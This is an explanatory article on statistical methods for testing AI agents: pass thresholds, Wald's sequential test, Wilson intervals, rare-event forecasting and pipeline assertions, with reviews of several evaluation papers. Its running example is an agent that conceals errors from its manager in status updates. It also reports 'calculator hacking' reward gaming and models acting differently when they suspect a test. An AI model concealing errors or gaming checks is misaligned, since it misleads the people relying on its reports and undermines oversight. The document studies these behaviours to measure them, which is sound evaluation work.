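Another tool, *TERA*, makes tests faster without making them flakier. Dutta (2023) reports in a dissertation that statistical repair techniques have improved over 200 tests in more than 60 open-source libraries. This is good evidence that thresholds are practical when the result is a number and the program takes little compute to run.

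FASER's method would also work for agents. Bhardwaj suggests deliberate faults such as dropping an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool or replacing the model with a weaker one. In the status update example, a developer could delete the instruction to report errors and run some trials. If disclosure then fell from 92% to 80%, the developer would have a reason to want a rule that passes the agent at 92% and fails it at 80%.

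### At least 18 disclosures in 20

The simplest such rule runs a fixed number of trials and sets a minimum:

```python
def test_disclosure_rate():
    disclosures = sum(disclosed(run_trial()) for _ in range(20))
    assert disclosures >= 18
```

At 92%, the expected number of disclosures is 18.4, so the rule looks reasonable. The probability of each possible count follows from the binomial distribution, which covers repeated independent trials with two outcomes:

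    P(k concealments in n trials) = C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials, and q is the concealment rate. The agent passes with zero, one or two concealments. At its usual rate of 8%, these outcomes have probabilities of 18.9%, 32.8% and 27.1%, which add up to 79%, so the unchanged agent fails 21% of the time. At a concealment rate of 20%, the three probabilities add up to 21%, so the damaged agent passes about one time in five.

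| Rule | Fails the agent that discloses 92% of the time | Passes the agent that discloses 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 disclosure in 1 trial | 8% | 80% |
| At least 7 in 8 | 13% | 50% |
| At least 19 in 20 | 48% | 7% |
| At least 18 in 20 | 21% | 21% |
| At least 17 in 20 | 7% | 41% |
| At least 87 in 100 | 3% | 5% |

With 20 trials, changing the minimum number of successes reduces one error only by increasing the other. Making both small requires more trials. The eight-trial rule matches Red Hat's example, which requires success in at least 85% of eight runs. It is useful for detecting a collapse, but it misses half of all falls to an 80% success rate.

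These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Bhardwaj notes that some providers store the answer to a request and return it again when they receive an identical request. Twenty trials could then contain only a few separate draws.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A result of 18 in 20 is compatible with an excellent agent and with a mediocre one, yet the rule above has to return pass or fail. AgentAssay, the testing framework in Bhardwaj's technical report of March 2026, adds a third verdict. Its tests assert that the probability of success is at least θ:

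    P(the agent's output is acceptable) ≥ θ

The developer chooses a threshold θ, and AgentAssay uses the trials to compute a 95% confidence interval, a range that covers the true success rate in about 95% of repetitions. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above θ, fails if the whole interval is below θ, and is "inconclusive" if θ lies inside the interval.

With 184 disclosures in 200 trials, the interval runs from 87% to 95%. The agent therefore passes if θ is 85%, fails if θ is 96%, and gets an inconclusive verdict if θ is 90%. With only 20 trials, even a perfect record is inconclusive if θ is 85%, because the interval starts at 84%. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent succeeds in 90% of its trials and θ is 85%. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials, and becomes a pass at 200.

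The third verdict, inconclusive, is a clear improvement because it distinguishes a bad agent from a test that was too small. But it weakens the argument that engineers need a simple answer, because an inconclusive result requires a further decision, which AgentAssay leaves to a person.

An interval designed for one look at the data gives too many wrong verdicts if the developer keeps running trials, checks after every batch and stops at the first pass, because a poor agent can then pass on one lucky stretch. Developers who want to check results as they go need a method designed for repeated checks.

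### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a method, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. In the example, the hypotheses are that the agent discloses the error 92% of the time and that it does so 80% of the time. The developer also sets α, the chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 92%, to 5%, and β, the chance of missing the fall to 80%, to 10%.

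The test keeps a running total. Each trial adds the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at 80% than at 92%:

    disclosure:         ln(0.80 / 0.92) = −0.140
    concealment:        ln(0.20 / 0.08) = +0.916

    accept the agent at ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.251 or below
    signal a fall at    ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = +2.890 or above

A disclosure is weak evidence that the agent is good, because the bad agent also discloses most of the time. Seventeen disclosures in a row bring the total to −2.376, and the test accepts the agent. Four concealments in a row bring it to +3.665, and the test signals a regression (the agent has become worse). One concealment counts as much as about six and a half disclosures, so an agent that conceals once needs 23 disclosures to be accepted, and one that conceals twice needs 30.

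The unchanged agent starts with 17 straight disclosures about 24% of the time, so most tests take longer. Wald's formulas give an average of about 36 trials if the disclosure rate is 92% and 33 if it is 80%. The actual averages are slightly higher because the total usually overshoots the limit. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 69 for the same error rates, so stopping early saves nearly half the trials on average. As Bhardwaj points out, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average under either hypothesis.

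That report overstates the saving in one of its examples, a fall from 90% to 80%. It gives an average of 52 trials if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%, but its own formulas give about 54 in both cases.

Wald's test guarantees nothing about agents whose true rate falls between the two hypotheses. If the true disclosure rate is 87%, the running total has no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes about 50 trials on average, occasionally many more, and accepts the agent slightly more often than not. Developers therefore usually set a maximum number of trials. Bhardwaj recommends 30 for routine checks, which would stop many tests of agents with true rates between 80% and 92% before they reached a verdict. It is sensible to report those results as "inconclusive".

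### Comparing a version with the last one

To set a fixed θ, the developer must know what success rate is acceptable. AgentAssay can instead compare a new version of the agent with the previous one. The new version fails if the observed fall in its success rate is statistically significant and is at least δ, the smallest fall the developer cares about. A fall is significant if one this large would occur less than 5% of the time when the versions were equally good. Bhardwaj adds the δ condition so that a test with thousands of trials won't fail a version over a trivial difference.

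With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the number of trials for each version is:

    n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / δ²

For a fall from 92% to 80%, this gives 139 trials of each version. For a fall from 92% to 88%, which is a third of the size, it gives 960, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number. The developer can reuse stored trials of the old version if the conditions haven't changed.

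Contrary to Bhardwaj's claim, this many trials can't catch a true fall of δ at least 90% of the time, because of the second condition. If δ and the true fall are both 12 points, chance will put the observed fall below 12 about half the time, and the version can't fail in those cases. It fails in about 50% of tests, passes in 10% and gets an inconclusive verdict in 40%. A developer who wants to catch falls of 12 points should plan the number of trials for 12 but set the second condition lower, for example at 5.

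### What retries hide

Many teams already run flaky tests more than once. A plugin for pytest, the most common testing tool for Python, lets developers mark a test as flaky. By default, pytest then reruns the test after a failure and counts it as passed if the second attempt succeeds. Unlike a statistical threshold, this rule accepts one success however many failures came before it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The following figures are for k = 3.

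| Success rate in one attempt | Passes if any attempt succeeds | Passes only if all three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

If a test passes when any of three attempts succeeds, an agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 50% still passes seven times out of eight, though it has become useless for many purposes. Retries reduce false alarms, but they also make the test unlikely to catch even a large decline. Requiring all three attempts to succeed makes the decline obvious, but it fails an agent that still succeeds 90% of the time in more than a quarter of runs.

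FLEX sets the number of attempts at ln(1 − C) / ln f, rounded up, where f is the chance that one attempt fails and C is the desired chance that at least one passes. For a 99.9% chance of passing, an agent that conceals 8% of the time needs three attempts, and one that conceals half the time needs ten. This makes sense if the program is correct, as FLEX assumes, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an agent is honest.

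Retries are appropriate for timeouts and other failures unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If the agent conceals something, the evaluator should count that as a result.

### Why AgentAssay reports 86% against 0%

AgentAssay reports that it detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. Bhardwaj compared five methods on ten combinations of models and tasks, with 25 repetitions of each. The tasks covered online shopping, customer support and programming.

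| Method | Average number of new trials | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | 0% |
| Wald's sequential test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| The same, with an adjusted number of trials | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored transcripts | 0 | 94% |

A fingerprint summarises a transcript in 14 numbers, which cover such things as which tools the agent called, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. AgentAssay averages the fingerprints of two sets of trials and tests whether the averages differ by more than the usual variation between trials. This can reveal changes that don't affect success, such as a new version that gets the right answer by a slower route.

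The comparison provides little evidence about pass-or-fail testing, because the success rate was 100% for every model and task throughout the experiment. A correct test should therefore have reported no fall. Bhardwaj explains this in the body of the report, but the abstract includes only the contrast between 86% and 0%.

The 86% is also hard to interpret. To measure how well a test detects regressions, a researcher has to introduce some on purpose and count how many the test finds. The report says such experiments are still "in preparation". Until they are done, nobody can tell how many of the detections were harmful changes, harmless changes or false alarms. The figures also vary within the report, which gives 79% for the fingerprint method in one place and both 94% and 98% for the full system.

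Fingerprints may be useful as an early warning that something has changed, but they can't replace a count of concealments in the status update example. If a new version wrote updates twice as long but disclosed the error just as often, its fingerprint would change. Yet the fingerprint might hardly change if the new version concealed the error twice as often in updates of the usual length.

The reported savings need similar care. The sequential test needed 78% fewer trials than the fixed test, but it stopped at about 22 trials every time because every trial succeeded, which is the fastest way to pass. An agent that sometimes fails needs more trials, and by Wald's formulas the saving is closer to half. The full system reached a verdict with no new trials by analysing stored transcripts. But Bhardwaj explains that stored transcripts can't show whether a new version has become worse, because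 that version has not run yet.

AgentAssay is a single-author technical report. Its three verdicts and its use of Wald's test are based on well-established statistics and don't depend on its experiments. The claim that fingerprints detect regressions better than success rates do still needs to be tested on known regressions.

### False alarms across many tests

If each of fifty independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, even if no behaviour has changed. Replacing single trials with careful statistical tests therefore isn't enough to produce a suite that developers can trust.

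The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. With fifty tests, each may then raise a false alarm only 0.1% of the time. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a refinement that keeps the same overall guarantee but misses fewer real regressions. This method uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the agent has not become worse.

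Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.20 and 0.60. The correction starts with the smallest and compares it with 0.05/5, or 0.01. Since 0.004 is below that limit, the first test signals a regression. The next two p-values are also below their limits, which are 0.05/4 (0.0125) and 0.05/3 (about 0.0167). The fourth, 0.20, is above its limit of 0.05/2 (0.025), so the procedure stops with three regressions. The simple Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.01 and find only the first regression.

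Stricter limits make real regressions harder to detect. With 139 trials of each version, a single comparison detects a fall from 92% to 80% in 90% of cases. If the same comparison is one of fifty and has to meet a limit of 0.1%, it detects the fall in only about 44% of cases. Restoring the detection rate to 90% would take about 310 trials of each version.

Inconclusive verdicts also accumulate. In AgentAssay, a suite passes only if every test in it passes. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each of fifty independent tests, the suite passes about once in 200 runs. Nearly every change would then need a person's attention, which the automatic verdict was supposed to avoid.

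The correction also does not cover repeated runs of the suite. A team that tests twenty changes a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about one false alarm a day. The team can reduce false alarms by repeating a failed test with a new set of trials and acting only if it fails again. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, this cuts false alarms to 0.25% and detection to 81%. Each run of the test has enough trials to tell a good agent from a bad one, unlike a single trial attempted three times.

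## The case for measuring how often a behaviour occurs

A statistical threshold turns the number of concealments into a pass or a failure, but evaluators who favour measurement report the number itself. They argue that the agent in the example conceals an error with a probability of 8%, rather than always or never, and that this probability changes when somebody edits the instructions or replaces the model. A live test should therefore estimate the rate, and fail only if it can't produce an estimate, for instance because the connection to the model broke after 60 trials.

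A rate is also more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict. If staff ask the agent for 5,000 status updates a month, a rate of 8% means about 400 concealments, and halving the rate would prevent about 200 of them. Two teams can apply different limits to the same rate. A team that tightens its limit from 10% to 5% can check its old counts to see which versions would have met the new limit, which a list of old passes wouldn't show. Teams can also add counts from runs under the same conditions, so 16 in 200 and 14 in 200 make 30 in 400.

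Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) makes a similar argument about sets of exam-like questions. The observed average depends partly on which questions the set happens to contain, so researchers should care about the average over all the questions the set could have contained, which the observed average only estimates.

### Deciding beforehand what to count

The evaluator first has to define the behaviour, for example by deciding whether an agent that writes only "some figures may still change" in its update has disclosed the error. If 6 of the 16 flagged updates are this vague, the rate is 8% or 5%, depending on whether those 6 are counted, and an evaluator who decides after seeing the results can choose the more convenient figure. Anthropic suggests checking, for any task, whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

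The evaluator also has to define which trials are eligible, because an agent can't conceal an error it never found. Suppose an evaluator starts 250 trials, and in 50 of them the agent never opens the file that reveals the error. Sixteen concealments are then 6.4% of all trials but 8% of the trials in which the agent had something to conceal. Either figure can be useful, but the first also depends on how often the agent finds the error. The rule for excluding trials shouldn't depend on the verdict, and the evaluator should report how many trials it excluded.

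Evaluators should also fix the number of eligible trials in advance, because an evaluator who stops when the rate looks good will tend to report rates that are too low. Each trial needs a fresh copy of the files and a fresh answer from the model. If the agent can read notes it left in an earlier trial, the two trials are not independent.

The test itself can then be short:

```python
def test_measure_concealment():
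    trials = run_eligible_trials(200)      # the agent found the error
    assert len(trials) == 200              # otherwise there is no estimate
    flags = sum(detector(t) for t in trials)
    report(flags, len(trials), interval(flags, len(trials)))
```

The result of measuring how often a behaviour occurs might be "16 of 200, 8.0%, 95% interval 5.0% to 12.6%". The counts matter because 2 of 25 is also 8% but would be much weaker evidence.

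Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure at OpenAI on a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They fixed the detector's instructions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and registered their hypotheses. They froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at how often it misbehaved with real users, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

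### The standard error

The uncertainty in a rate follows from the uncertainty in one trial. Score a concealment as 1 and a disclosure as 0, and let p be the true rate. The average score is p. A concealment lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a disclosure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is:

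    p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent trials add up, so the total count in n trials has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

    standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a rate of 8% and 200 trials, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. If runs differed only by chance, a run of 200 trials would typically miss the true rate by about that much. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, halving it takes four times as many trials.

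The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For 16 concealments in 200, the interval is 4.2% to 11.8%. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results approximately follow.

### When the bell curve is a poor guide

This approximation can fail badly when there are few trials or few concealments. After 20 trials without a concealment, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that would mean 20 trials were enough to establish the rate with certainty. After two concealments in 20 trials, the interval starts at an impossible −3%.

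Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 trials, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They give no exact number of trials above which the approximation is safe, because that depends on the situation.

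When a behaviour is rare, the number of concealments matters as well as the number of trials. With 200 trials of the example agent, the simple interval happens to contain the true rate of 8% about 95% of the time. With 20 trials, it does so only 81% of the time, mainly because there is a 19% chance of seeing no concealments.

The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, avoids most of these problems. The simple method computes one standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method considers every possible true rate, computes the standard error that each would imply, and keeps the rates for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives:

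    centre     = (r + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
    half-width = (z/2n) × √( 4n r(1 − r) + z² ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate and z is 1.96. For 16 in 200, the centre is 8.8% and the half-width is 3.8 points, so the interval runs from 5.0% to 12.6%. Both ends can be checked against the observed rate of 8%. At a true rate of 5.0%, the standard error would be 1.54 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.0 points, the distance from 5.0% to 8%. At 12.6%, the same calculation gives 4.6 points, the distance from 12.6% to 8%.

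The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the concealment rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 16 or more concealments, and its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 16 or fewer.

| Concealments | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 2 of 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
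| 16 of 200 | 4.2% to 11.8% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 4.6% to 12.7% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval for ordinary use because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 16 in 200, it gives the same range as Wilson's, 5.0% to 12.6%.

The exact interval is the better choice when the behaviour is rare and somebody will rely on the 95% figure. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, whereas Wilson's interval contains it only about 95% of the time and sometimes much less. If the true rate were just under 0.09%, for example, a single concealment in 200 trials would put Wilson's lower limit above it, so the interval would contain the true rate only 84% of the time.

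### How many trials a comparison needs

Evaluators often want to know whether a new version conceals less than the old one. The number of trials follows from the formula for comparing two versions in the previous section, with two changes. The multiplier 1.645 becomes 1.96, because the rate may have moved in either direction. And 1.282 becomes 0.842, because evaluators commonly accept 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For rates of 8% and 4%:

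    n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.04² ≈ 550

| Rates to tell apart | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 255 |
| 8% and 4% | 550 |
| 8% and 6% | 2,550 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 471,000 |

With 200 trials of each version, the evaluator would detect a fall from 8% to 4% only about 39% of the time. If the counts came out at 16 and 8, the 95% interval for the fall would run from −0.6 to 8.6 points. Because that range includes both no change and a fall of 8 points, it would be a mistake to report that the two versions are equally honest. The evaluator would need more trials to tell.

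Anthropic recommends this kind of calculation before an evaluation starts, partly because it can show that the evaluation isn't worth running. A team that can run only 100 trials per version may decide to look for large changes and ignore small ones.

### One success in k trials, or k in a row

People who use an agent repeatedly may care more about a series of attempts than a single one. Two measures describe such a series, and they match the two ways of scoring retries in the previous section. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each trial succeeds with probability s, pass^k equals s^k.

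Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. A programmer who asks for ten solutions and can test them needs only one that works, but a manager who reads ten status updates needs all of them to be honest. Suppose an agent discloses errors 92% of the time and writes one update on each of ten reports that contain errors. The chance that all ten updates disclose the error is 0.92^10, or 43%, so the agent will more likely than not mislead the manager at least once.

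For harmful behaviour, the pass@k formula gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Both measures magnify the uncertainty in the rate. The interval of 5.0% to 12.6% for concealment becomes 26% to 60% for the chance of ten disclosures in a row. An evaluator who reported only 43% would make the result look far more precise than it is.

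The evaluator should also compute pass^k for each task separately and then take the average, because applying these formulas to an average success rate over different tasks gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, for an average of 70%. Raising 70% to the tenth power gives 3%. But the chance of ten successes in a row is 35% on the first task and 0.1% on the second, which averages about 17%.

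### Behaviours too rare to count

If an agent conceals an error once in 10,000 updates, a set of 1,000 trials will show no concealment 90% of the time. Yet a company that produces a million such updates a year should expect about 100 concealments. An evaluator needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour takes many trials. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of occurrences. Sixteen instances of concealment therefore give a relative error of about 25%, whether they come from 200 trials or 160,000. If the rate of concealment is one in 10,000, it takes 160,000 trials to expect 16 instances.

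Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a few samples can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one greedy answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

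*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for trying to predict rare failures before they happen. Some prompts are much more likely than others to trigger a behaviour, and many users will eventually send riskier prompts than any the evaluator tried. The method estimates how quickly the highest risk from any single prompt grows as the number of prompts increases.

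They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that this particular prompt produces the behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

    score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, which the FLEX tool also uses, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

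Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1 in 100 have a p of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its value. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

| Riskiest prompt in | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | tested |
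| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | tested |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | forecast |

So the evaluator would expect at least one of 100,000 users to send a prompt with about a one-in-eight chance of triggering the behaviour, even though no tested prompt triggered it more than one time in a hundred.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts designed to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts of the riskiest prompt's probability were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. Since 72% of these were still within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores,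 was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information. This is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled actual answers to 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and may behave differently when it can take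 the actions itself.

The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the straight line has already begun within the ten highest scores, and a few unusual prompts can tilt a line fitted to ten points. Deployments in the tests had at most a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation, far fewer than a popular service receives. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* is most useful for warning that a risk may appear at scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method gives a forecast, not a precise estimate of how likely a particular rare event is.

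### Making a rare behaviour common

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability for each prompt by a different route, called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it produces the behaviour often, sample from the altered copy, and then correct for the alteration. Each answer gets a weight:

    weight = probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the altered copy

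The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers. Suppose that the altered copy conceals the error in 250 of 500 trials, and that each of these 250 answers is 5,000 times less likely in the original model, giving it a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original model would probably have produced no such answers in 500 trials. In practice, the weights differ between answers. If the altered copy is too unlike the original, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate, so Angell and colleagues search for an alteration that keeps the two models similar.

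In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, so most outside evaluators can't use it on closed models. They tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length. They give a formula for longer conversations, but it multiplies the ratios from every step, so small differences between the models could accumulate over an agent's many actions.

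Nobody has yet found a method for sampling rare behaviours that works well in general. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways of sampling them, using simple text patterns to stand in for behaviours such as profanity or a sudden change of language. None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to how the original model produces the behaviour. For now, an evaluator who sees no concealments in 1,000 trials of a closed model should report an upper limit of about 0.4% rather than a rate of zero.

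### A rate belongs to its prompts and settings

The main objection to measuring rates is that a rate holds only for the prompts and settings that produced it. The 8% may apply only to one wording of one request about one error. The rate could be very different with a curt manager, a larger error or a different set of tools, and repeating the original prompt would not reveal this. A narrow interval around the 8% might even mislead readers into thinking that the evaluator knows how the agent behaves in general.

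The evidence for this objection is strong. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but users will also phrase their requests in many ways.

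Evaluators can answer this objection by sampling scenarios as well as trials. They can vary the size of the error, the person who asks, the wording and the length of the task, and draw the combinations at random from a list that resembles real use. The average then describes the full range of scenarios, and the results for each scenario show where the concealments occur.

The calculation of the standard error changes when the rate varies between scenarios. Suppose that an agent conceals an error 32% of the time in a quarter of all scenarios and never in the rest, which makes the overall rate 8%. An evaluator who runs one scenario 200 times will measure a rate of either about 32% or zero. Ten trials in each of 20 scenarios give a standard error of 3.5 points, while one trial in each of 200 scenarios gives 1.9. New scenarios therefore improve the estimate of the overall rate more than repeated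 trials of old ones do. Repeated trials are still necessary for finding out in which scenarios the agent conceals the error.

If an evaluator runs several trials per scenario but treats them all as independent, the confidence interval will be too narrow. Anthropic found that on popular question sets where groups of questions share a text, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that ignores this grouping. The usual correction for grouping becomes unreliable with little data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

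Using the same scenarios for both versions of an agent also reduces the number of trials needed to compare them, because differences in difficulty between scenarios partly cancel out. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions. If two versions' results had a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 4% would take roughly half as many trials.

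There is encouraging but incomplete evidence that a sample of scenarios can predict behaviour on new ones. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests.

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and used the rate of misbehaviour in these answers as their forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare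 this method with using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the chosen prompts. The new model also seemed to suspect a test about as rarely as it did with real users, which matters because models sometimes behave differently when they think someone is testing them.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model was about as accurate, partly because many rates had barely changed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that replaying conversations, too, loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

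The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that had first appeared in an earlier model. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, so that only the simulated environment could differ from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that if the environment had been simulated perfectly, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator of the status update agent should therefore take as much care over the tools and files in each trial as over the wording of the request.

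## The case for asserting only what the evaluator built

A measured rate can be wrong because of a bug in the code that produced it. Suppose a colleague renames the field that holds the agent's final message, but the detector still looks for the old name. It finds no messages and flags nothing, so the next 200 trials give a concealment rate of 0% with a narrow confidence interval. An evaluator could not detect the mistake from these statistics. Evaluators who measure behaviour therefore still need pass-or-fail tests, which they can apply to their own detection pipeline while recording everything about the model as a measurement.

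### Failures that somebody can fix

When a test fails, an engineer stops other work and looks for a mistake. The interruption is worthwhile if the mistake is in code the engineer can change. An evaluator can usually repair a broken detector the same day, but can't repair a model that another company trained. If `test_model_does_not_conceal` fails, the evaluator can only change the prompt, the threshold or the number of retries, and adjusting those until the test passes would make the evaluation worse.

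This suggests that evaluators should assert a condition only if it must hold whenever their code is correct, so that every failure means a bug. They should record other results without asserting them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes the usual alternative, in which developers can't tell whether an agent test failed because of a defect, random sampling, a problem in the environment or some mixture of these.

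Checks that meet the criterion don't accumulate false alarms as statistical tests do, so evaluators don't need to correct for the number of checks. Most are also cheap, because they run on stored transcripts or with a stub in place of the model. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each trial of a complex agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Teams won't pay that after every edit, but they can afford to check their detectors each time.

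### Six properties and the bugs they catch

In the status update example, each trial can end in one of three verdicts. The agent concealed the error, disclosed it, or never noticed it and was therefore ineligible. If the pipeline can't reach a verdict, it records an error instead. These assertions then depend only on the evaluator's code:

| Assertion | A bug that would break it |
|---|---|
| Every trial ends in a valid verdict or a recorded error | The detector returns nothing for an empty update, or returns "Concealed" when the counting code expects "concealed" |
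| Verdicts and errors add up to the number of trials started | A crash loses 40 trials, or a retry counts one trial twice |
| A trial that times out never counts as "disclosed" | The code marks every trial "disclosed" at the start and changes this only if the detector flags it |
| Every transcript with a verdict is complete | The logging code cuts off long tool results |
| A code-based detector gives a stored transcript the same verdict twice | The detector carries something over from the previous transcript |
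| Planted transcripts get their known verdicts | A pattern that looks for the word "error" misses "mistake" |

A planted transcript is one whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows, because the evaluator wrote it or because people read a real transcript and agreed on the verdict. The fifth assertion applies only to detectors written in ordinary code. A detector that is a model can change its verdict without any bug, so evaluators have to measure its consistency.

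The second assertion is that the outcome counts add up to the number of trials started. An evaluator who starts 260 trials might find 16 concealments, 184 disclosures, 50 ineligible trials and 10 errors, which add up to 260. If the total were 220, the concealment rate could still be 8%, but 40 trials would be unaccounted for.

A complete transcript needs a definition that code can check. For example, a transcript might count as complete if every tool call has a result and the last entry gives the reason the trial ended. If the provider drops the connection mid-trial, the pipeline should record an error instead of a verdict, so that the completeness assertion applies only to trials with a verdict.

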